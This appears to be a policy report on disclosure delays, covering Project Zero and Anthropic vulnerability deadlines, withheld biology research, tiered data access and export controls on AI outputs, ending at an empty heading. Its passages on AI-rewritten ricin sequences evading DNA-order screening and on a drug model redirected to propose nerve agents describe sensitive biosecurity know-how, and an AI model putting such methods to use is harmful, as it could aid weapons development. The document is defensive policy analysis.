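### Project Zero, from 90 days to 30

Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to find software flaws, and gave software makers 90 days to fix each one before publishing it. The team enforced the limit even against large companies. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, Google published a flaw in 2015 before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

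By the start of 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within the 90 days, according to a team statement quoted by Security Magazine. The team credited its policy with much faster patching. But the figure has no comparison group, so it is unclear how many flaws the makers would have fixed in time without the policy.

Project Zero has since changed the rule several times. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even when a patch came out earlier, so the 90 days had to cover both writing the patch and getting users to install it (Willis, 2021). In 2021 the team separated the two with its *90+30 policy*. If a maker patched a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch to publish the details. A maker that needed up to 14 more days could ask for a grace period, which moved publication to day 120. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline for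 a patch was seven days instead of 90.

In July 2025 the team added an early notice. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the maker and product, the date of the report and the deadline (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). Willis (2025) was concerned about the "upstream patch gap", in which a project has a fix ready but the companies that use its code in their own products have not passed it on. Those companies can learn from the notice that a flaw has been reported, but attackers can also use it to choose which product to search. That information is more useful to attackers when an AI system can do the searching.

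On 13 November 2026, the team replaced 90+30 with a policy it calls "Full X", under which it publishes details X days after the report, whatever the maker has done. X started at 90 and is scheduled to fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The table shows the day details become public.

| Rule | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 | No patch |
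|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | 77 | 113 | 90 |
| Full 90 (2020, and again from November 2026) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Full 30 (from January 2028) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The 90+30 rule was partly a conditional hold, since a patch changed the date of publication. Full X is a plain cooling-off period, with details published after X days whether or not there is a patch. For a maker that patches on day 47, the move to Full 90 delays publication by 13 days, from day 77 to day 90. From 2028, the details would be published on day 30, 17 days before the same maker's patch was ready.

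The first of Silvanovich's two reasons for dropping the condition is that language models can now work out the flaw from the patch very quickly. The team therefore considers it a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption that attacks follow a patch with no delay. Under that assumption, withholding the details for another 30 days protects nobody and may create a false sense of safety.

The other reason for a fixed date is that it lets software run the whole disclosure process. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It often had to write to a maker several times to settle whether one flaw counted as fixed, and makers have begun to use remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off the faulty code.

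The makers that receive most of the team's reports worried that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that companies might fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of worse ones reported by other people, or give up on a deadline they could not meet. The team chose a gradual schedule in response. The team will still make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

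### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

A long disclosure window protects users only while the flaw stays secret. Two 2017 studies estimated how soon other people independently find the same flaw, and their results differed widely.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined 207 exploits (working attacks) for flaws unknown to the software's makers. A private research group had kept the flaws secret at various times between 2002 and 2016, and Ablon and Bogart checked which had since become public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

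*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a cryptography library. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws were each found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

Both results could be right, because they describe different flaws. The exploits in RAND's sample came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay hidden, and the study could count a rediscovery only if it became public. The bug records cover popular products that many people search at once, often for a reward. Neither study could detect cases in which an attacker found a flaw and told nobody.

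If the risk of rediscovery is constant from day to day, RAND's figure works out to about 0.016% a day and the 90-day Android figure to about 0.25%, some 15 times higher. If everyone who rediscovered a vulnerability were malicious, the waiting-time model from the previous section, with the same invented values for harm and cost, would give a best wait of about 55 days at RAND's rate and 36 days at the Android rate.

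The risk has probably grown since. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though part of that rise may reflect more reports overall. Anthropic also says it is seeing more rediscovery, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, but gives no rate.

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identifies several flaws that maintainers appear to have patched before Anthropic reported them. It also cites an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. The maintainers and AISLE were defenders, but attackers can use similar models.

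### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start on attackers. Separately, it used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its disclosure policy covers the flaws that Anthropic itself finds, and takes a report through these steps:

1. A human researcher confirms the flaw. The report states that AI found it and includes a proposed patch if there is one.
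2. If a project has many flaws, Anthropic first tries to agree on a pace with its maintainers.
3. The window starts when the report goes out. It lasts 90 days under the earlier terms and, from 2027, 30 days for serious flaws or 45 for others.
4. If the maintainers have not replied after 15 days (30 under the earlier terms), Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
5. Maintainers who are making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days.
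6. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days (previously 45) before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

Anthropic's disclosure deadline for a flaw that attackers are already using is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. When the same mistake affects many projects, Anthropic aims to warn all their maintainers before publishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company will negotiate the schedule for hard-to-update software, such as that in critical infrastructure. The policy does not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's OSS Scanner.

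Garrity complained that the earlier version of the policy contradicted itself, and the current version keeps the same wording. It commits to sharing details when the window closes or a patch appears, whichever is first, but also to waiting after a patch. This probably means that a general description comes first and the technical details later, although the policy does not define the difference.

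Suppose Sorrel's laboratory followed the new terms, read this way, for a serious flaw in the compression library. If the maintainers patched it on day 20, the laboratory would publish a description that day and the technical details on day 50. If they did not patch it, the laboratory would publish everything on day 30, or on day 44 with an extension. Patching therefore gives maintainers more time before the details come out, an incentive that Project Zero has removed.

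The two policies also differ on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw, so it should not change the disclosure date. Anthropic gives less time for the worst flaws, so the rating matters. Claude's ratings tend to be too high. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and confirmed that level for 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic usually accepts the maintainers' rating when its own differs, so maintainers who call a serious flaw moderate can gain 15 days.

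OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, published in June 2025, covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. It keeps reports private at first and, unlike Project Zero's policy, leaves the timeline open-ended by default. This helps when the maintainer is an overloaded volunteer or the flaw takes months to repair. But it also gives up the pressure that Arora and colleagues measured, so slow software makers have less reason to fix flaws quickly than they do under Project Zero's policy.

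### Keeping a secret that others can check

Outsiders normally cannot tell how many flaws a company is withholding, or for how long. Anthropic addresses this with a public ledger of hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Changing one letter of a document changes its hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct an unknown report from its hash.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company puts the details of a flaw into a document in a fixed format, computes a 512-bit hash of it and publishes only the hash and a date. After sending the report to the maintainers, it adds the flaw's severity. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and releases the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed.

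The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. It lets outsiders notice a missed deadline. In June, Garrity found ten entries past 90 days and still hidden, with 168 more due within a month. But a matching hash does not prove that a flaw is real, and the dates come from Anthropic's records, which can show a finding as older than its published hash.

### Reports and patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that scans of open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May 2026. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had assessed by then, 1,587 (90.6%) were real. The table compares the May totals, some of which come from The Decoder, with those on Anthropic's November dashboard, which covers 680 projects.

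| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, reports rose by about 149 a week and known patches by about 23. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, which fits Anthropic's statement that maintainers asked it to slow down.

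The patch count is a lower bound because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to scan for the fixes. Also, not every report should lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers may also reasonably choose not to fix a real flaw.

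In another way, the count flatters the result. It records that a patch exists, but users may not have installed it.

The two sets of figures still allow a rough test of a fixed window. The 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all at least 164 days old on 2 November, well past the 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, 967 of them, or 61%, would have had no known patch. The true share may be lower because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, but some of the patches must belong to later reports, which would make it higher.

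Anthropic's statement that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average seems to conflict with this. If the average covers only flaws that already have patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. In May, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were patched.

Flaws also stay secret before the window starts. It starts when the report goes out, and many findings have not yet been reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November but had reported only 1,862. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of known flaws, but Anthropic says it has many real ones that it lacks the capacity to report. In June, Garrity estimated that working through all the candidates would take about 2.4 years. At the average pace since May, the candidates still unreported in November would take more than four years, though review will rule out many of them.

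A flaw that waits a year in this queue stays secret for about 15 months if the disclosure window is 90 days, and about 13 months if it is 30 days. The shorter window therefore reduces the total time by only about 13%. Spacing out reports to avoid overloading maintainers makes the queue longer.

Companies that search their own code have had an easier time fixing flaws. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses a publicly available Claude model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed mostly to these companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but this count does not show whether the partners kept up with the patching.

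### Shorter windows or longer ones?

Anthropic defends its shorter windows by arguing that the old ones assumed that fixes "moved at human speed" and that two people seldom found the same flaw. Models can now help to find flaws and write fixes. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that keeping the longer deadline would have meant letting attackers set it. He also warned that organisations that install patches once a month now fall behind the pace of disclosure.

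Critics reply that a deadline does not give maintainers more time to fix flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", ITPro reported. The security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Its director of coordinated disclosure, Josh Bressers, said the industry was well past the point where it could simply patch faster.

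Much depends on whether the maintainers can respond faster under pressure. Suppose a project needs 90 days to patch a flaw, however hard anyone pushes. Publishing on day 30 gives every attacker the details 60 days before the patch. If the flaw stays secret for those 60 days, the chance that someone else finds it is about 14% at the 2017 Android rate, or 77% at ten times that rate. On these numbers, secrecy is still the smaller risk unless users can protect themselves without a patch once they know about the flaw, for instance by switching off the affected feature.

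A short disclosure window is much better for a company that could patch in 30 days but would otherwise take 90, because the company may fix the flaw two months sooner. No single deadline suits both that company and one that needs more time. Anthropic's extensions and pacing allow for this difference but require more negotiation, while Project Zero has chosen a rule it can automate.

The case for withholding details after a patch is weaker. Project Zero only assumes that attacks follow a patch instantly, but the GLM-5.3 experiment with Firefox fixes gives that assumption some support. Withholding the technical details for 30 days may still hinder attackers who lack the skill or money to recover them. It does little against capable attackers, and users who think the flaw is still secret may delay installing the patch.

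Announcing a shorter deadline is also easier than keeping to it. When Anthropic cut its future deadlines in November, it gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the existing 90-day limit. That was probably better for users than publishing a large batch of unpatched flaws, but maintainers who expect such extensions have less reason to hurry to meet the deadline.

Adding capacity would help under either policy. On 25 June 2026, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. It is also meant to give them a single standard process for disclosure. A team that sees reports from several AI companies could set a combined pace for those reports, which no single laboratory can work out.

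## What has delaying or withholding dangerous biology research shown?

Withholding dangerous biology research has helped most when someone could build a specific defence during the wait. Between 2023 and 2025, a team led by Microsoft kept quiet about a gap in the screening of DNA orders while software makers closed it. In three earlier cases, scientists withheld the methods for altering a flu virus, the sequence of a toxin and a list of poisonous molecules, but this apparently led to no new defence.

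### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams then altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*.

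The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It wanted the journals to leave out the information others would need to repeat the experiments. It judged that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk. But the board had no legal power to stop publication or order changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

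Authorised researchers would still receive the full methods. The board's chair said the board did not mean to keep the methods from anyone with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The plan therefore combined an indefinite hold for the public with tiered access for specialists.

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the pause lasted about a year. Like Anthropic's delay in training its next model, it postponed the work itself.

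The redaction never took effect. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to consider revised papers, which included more information about how the altered viruses spread. The board then recommended publishing both in full.

*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. Board members had decided that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, one of the members, said they also couldn't make redaction work. There was no good international channel for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job.

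*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's later, after he had obtained a Dutch export licence. The dispute had held back Kawaoka's methods for about five months after the vote, although the journals had planned to publish redacted versions in March. The journals did not wait for a vaccine or a treatment before releasing the papers. The board's estimate of the danger had changed, as had its hope that someone would manage restricted access. This is some evidence that a delay can help people reconsider, but it can't show which of the board's two judgments was right.

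### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 scientists reported a botulinum toxin made by bacteria from a baby with botulism. Existing antitoxins did not neutralise it in the standard mouse test. This was alarming because early antitoxin is the only drug treatment that makes the disease milder and speeds recovery (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016, *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*). The discoverers published their finding but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

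The condition for ending this hold was less simple than it looked. In a second study, existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin, according to the review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*. Researchers then renamed it as a hybrid of two known types. Depending on the product, the antitoxins were still between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against it than against the usual toxins. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* describes the same reversal. The first report had found no neutralisation, even with a far higher ratio of antitoxin to toxin than later researchers needed.

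So the discoverers had been waiting for something that already existed, at least in a weak form. A product that works 500 times less efficiently may or may not count as a treatment, depending on the dose a patient needs and the supply available. A laboratory that sets a condition like this should say in advance what test will be run, who will run it and what result is good enough.

The correction also depended on other laboratories being able to study the toxin. By February 2016, Pellett and colleagues, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had purified it and described it as a hybrid. Some specialists therefore had the essential information within about three years of the first report. If the discoverers had withheld both the sequence and the bacteria from everyone, nobody else could have found the mistake.

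### The list of toxic molecules

In 2022 a team reported that it had used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours the model proposed about 40,000, or roughly 110 a minute. These included the nerve agent VX and unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The researchers published the result as a warning but withheld the new structures, and they did not make any of the molecules.

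Nobody knows how many would have worked. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that any particular structure was toxic.

The hold on the list of 40,000 untested molecules has no end date or condition for release, and it's hard to think of a suitable one. No one can prepare an antidote to each molecule. The hold probably gives limited protection, because a person who could run a similar model would not need the list. It mainly keeps the list from people who lack the skill to produce their own, and they would still have to make the chemical.

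Withholding the list of structures also does very little harm, because readers can understand the warning without it and the list has no obvious peaceful use that would justify releasing it. In the waiting-time model, the daily cost c is close to zero, so an indefinite hold is reasonable even if the protection is modest.

### The gap in DNA screening

Making a designed protein requires DNA that encodes it, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI tools to rewrite the sequence of ricin, a plant toxin, while trying to preserve its structure. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of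 these variants for them, and the variants went undetected.

The team told a few trusted contacts, including White House officials, and modelled its next steps on software security practice. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) describes ten months of confidential work with companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test and improve the screening tools. Around July 2024, the team disclosed the problem and the fixes to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and other organisations. The team posted a preprint in December 2024 and published the paper in *Science* in October 2025.

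By then the team had extended the test from ricin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. They had generated roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

Before the fixes, detection varied greatly from tool to tool. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reported that one tool flagged about 23% of the variants and that in some cases no ricin variants were caught. After most suppliers had updated their software, average detection was 72%, apparently counting every variant. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 97% for the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original. The 23% is one tool's result and the later figures are averages, so the difference between them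 does not measure the improvement.

The 97% figure is also based on predictions, because nobody made the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that making and testing them would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it.

This case had a fix because the flaw was in the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, rather than in the body's defenses against ricin. Getting a few dozen companies to update their software is far easier than persuading millions of people to install a browser update. But some suppliers do not screen orders at all, Ticong reports, and a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine can avoid suppliers altogether. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a US order from 2023 that encourages makers of these machines to screen their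 customers.

The fixes will also become outdated. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist and co-wrote the study, said in a Microsoft podcast that he would like to see the exercise repeated every six months because the AI tools it used were already two years old.

### Two years, of which the defence took less than half

Wittmann said in the same podcast that the screening companies had patched the original flaw within a week or two. The team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two months. It then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish.

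Some of that time was useful, since the first patch covered only ricin and the team still had to check that the approach worked for other proteins. But even the full ten months of confidential work made up less than half of the two years. Most of the rest was spent working out who would look after the sensitive details and decide who could see them, a question the H5N1 dispute had left open.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The authors found a custodian in the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, another of the study's authors, described three tiers of restricted material:

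- the rewritten protein sequences
- the sequences together with the screening results for each
- the code that produced them

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can respond. Horvitz adds that IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and that an endowment pays for the scheme so it can continue indefinitely. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over.

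The authors sorted the material by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. They restricted the code, for example, because a finished pipeline would save such a person work. They used the same test to decide what else could be published, and the final paper includes much that the preprint had left out.

### When did waiting help?

| Case | What was withheld | By whom | For how long | Condition for release | What changed meanwhile |
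|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | Experimental methods | Authors and journals, after a US board's request | About 5 months | None; the board reversed its advice | The board's estimate of the danger |
| Botulinum toxin | Genetic sequence | The discoverers | Under 3 years, at least for some specialists | A treatment | Tests showed that existing antitoxins worked, though weakly |
| Toxic molecules | Chemical structures | The authors | Indefinitely | None | No specific defence appeared |
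| DNA screening | The flaw itself, then sequences and code | The Microsoft-led team | About 10 months before telling the industry; 2 years before the *Science* paper | Fixes in wide use; for the restricted data, approval by IBBIS | Suppliers improved their screening software |

In the DNA screening case, the team knew who the defenders were and told them early. The defenders had a task they could finish, and the team had variants to test the result on. The other cases lacked at least one of these. There were many possible defenders against H5N1, but no organisation to pass them the details. The botulinum discoverers named a defence but didn't settle how to recognise it, and in the toxic molecules case nobody had a task to do.

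Most of what is known about this success comes from the people who ran the project, and nobody has shown that an attacker would otherwise have used the gap. Diggans told Michigan Public that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people trying to misuse made-to-order DNA may be very close to zero. The absence of attacks since 2023 therefore doesn't show that secrecy prevented any, though the patch may still be worth having because a single successful attack could do great harm.

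Sorrel's laboratory could do the same with some of its proteins. If one of its designs passed a DNA supplier's screen, the laboratory could send the design to the screening companies that day and withhold it from everyone else until the companies had updated their software. A deadline would discourage the companies from delaying, as it does software makers. Even after the update, the laboratory would have to decide whether to publish the design, because some suppliers do not screen.

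### The scientific case against withholding

Scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat the work and catch mistakes. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* links this norm of open publication to peer review and international progress in research, and calls the board's request unprecedented. The botulinum case shows why the norm matters, since later tests overturned the alarming claim. Tiered access answers part of the objection to withholding methods by letting approved researchers repeat the work, but errors are more likely to survive because fewer people can check for them.

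Withholding research can also hamper surveillance, because health agencies that monitor birds for dangerous flu mutations need to know which ones to look for. The US board proposed giving the details to authorised researchers, but the plan failed in 2012 because no one could deliver the details. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would help once an outbreak had begun, but bird monitoring is meant to detect the danger earlier.

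A further objection is that access may depend on where a scientist works. A panel of American advisers proposed limits on knowledge that the whole world might need, and *One Study, Two Paths* warns that such controls could weaken cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Domestic systems have problems too. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, that scientists find some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They want guaranteed response times and a neutral body to hear appeals. IBBIS lets applicants without a recognised affiliation explain why they lack one, which should help independent researchers if the committee accepts their explanations.

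Secrecy also makes people less likely to believe a danger is real. Alexanian said that protein designers who had read several vague papers on AI and biosecurity found the Microsoft study more convincing because it included data. Without such evidence, companies have less reason to pay for a defence.

The main reply is that a laboratory can publish withheld work later but cannot take it back once it is published. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, even a small chance of contributing to one may outweigh a large loss to science. That argument is strongest when the withheld material would save an attacker a lot of work, and weak when the attacker is a government with its own laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by Ticong, worries that attention to software flaws distracts from secret state weapons programmes.

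Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, found no consensus on how to oversee dangerous biology research. More than a decade later, Alexanian said there was still none on how to handle dangerous biological information. Some of the people her team consulted thought nobody should ever share it, while others thought no one could build defences without it.

### Tiered access to data and models

Recent proposals would apply controls earlier, to the data used to train biological AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues divide data into five levels by how much it might help a model design dangerous pathogens.

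| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access, activity logs, rate limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | As above, plus accredited identity and hardware keys |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | As above, plus approval of each use and a secure computing environment |
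| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | As above, plus screening in advance |

The rate limits at level 1 are egress limits on a database. They work better here than on Sorrel's outputs, because training a model usually takes data in bulk. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their programs where the data is kept, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay there.

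There is some evidence that withholding training data limits what a model can do. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain virus data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Other researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and its predictions about such viruses improved. Leaving data out of an open model therefore offers little protection against someone who can get the data elsewhere.

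The scheme covers only newly created data, so it would not withdraw data that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that the scheme would need revision if models could learn dangerous skills from ordinary sequences alone. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 proposal, likewise covers only a narrow set of pathogen data.

Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, is concerned about too little access to data rather than too much. He argues that American biological data sit in separate, incompatible collections, which holds back both science and security. A common system of managed access could make data that are currently hard to obtain easier to use.

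Other proposals concern the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts tools into four levels of risk. The checks on a user would depend on the tool's level and the kind of access requested. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme the company is building to give vetted institutions a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI considers an institution's safety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder useful research.

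Such schemes work only for tools that someone still controls. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3% of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, classed 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open source.

### US policy

American rules on dangerous pathogen research have mostly been conditions on public funding. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the NIH guidelines on genetic engineering bind only institutions that accept the agency's grants. Policies on dual-use research, which could serve both useful and harmful ends, have the same limit. Under these policies, scientists must judge whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, a standard that Bloomfield and colleagues consider too vague.

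The government took a similar approach to DNA suppliers. A 2024 framework directed federal research money to companies that screen their orders, but Diggans said in the 2025 Microsoft podcast that officials were rewriting it.

A private laboratory without federal funding, which Sorrel's might be, would therefore face few binding rules of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would cover every scientist who produces new pathogen data, whoever funds the work. They also want Congress to fund secure computing that small laboratories could use. They accept that national rules won't be enough in the long run, because a dataset published openly in one country is available in every other.

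## What do export controls show about restricting AI-generated information?

Export controls can work when a known sender passes a specific document to a known recipient, but they work badly when an AI system writes new answers for thousands of strangers. American law counts some technical information as an export, and a model's answer can fit the same definitions. But when the US government applied these rules to two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

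### How information becomes an export

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

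ITAR and the EAR both cover information as well as goods. ITAR controls "technical data", the information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. The EAR controls "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a drawing of a missile part abroad can therefore require a licence even if the part stays in the country.

Information can also count as exported without crossing a border. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Ohio who gives a controlled design to a visiting Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil. The rule does not apply to releases to American citizens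 or lawful permanent residents.

Neither set of rules covers information that is already public. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by researchers at the Law Reform Institute, gives the usual reason, which is that controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate. The EAR exempt anything available to the public without limits on passing it on, including open websites, whereas ITAR lists particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish.

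Because of this exemption, a laboratory that delays publishing an AI system's reports or uses tiered access may need export licences that it would not need if it published everything. Once one of Sorrel's reports is on a public website, the EAR generally no longer apply to it. If the laboratory instead sends the report to one foreign customer under a non-disclosure agreement, the report is not public, and the laboratory needs a licence if the contents are controlled.

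### A licence as a wait

A licence requirement is a conditional hold that ends when the government approves the transfer. For dual-use items, BIS reviews the application first. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reports that the Defense, Energy and State departments also take part in reviews. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the timetable. Agencies that receive a referral have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior one. The clock stops in a few circumstances, such as when the government is waiting for more information from the applicant.

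The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average for 2024 was 60 days, and CSIS gives 38 days for the 2023 fiscal year. BIS notes that 62 days is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. The technology exporters that CSIS surveyed reported much longer averages, but its sample leans towards semiconductor exports, which face closer scrutiny.

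ITAR licences take less time on average. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) reports that a State Department official gave an average of 43 days. For South Korea, an ally, the average was 39 days. The department denied only three of the South Korean applications in three years, but it returned almost 28% without a decision because they were incomplete or it needed more information. An exporter whose application is returned has to fix it and wait again.

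If the 90-day benchmark passes without a decision, the exporter still has no licence, whereas a finder publishes when a disclosure window ends. A letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, although the law requires it to resolve them or refer them to the President within 90 days.

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. If Sorrel wrote 1,000 reports a day and each needed its own licence, the laboratory would file about that many in a month. A government that licensed AI answers one at a time would soon overload its licensing officers, who would be the reviewers in Naito's V × L ≤ C.

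### A flu paper and a bug report

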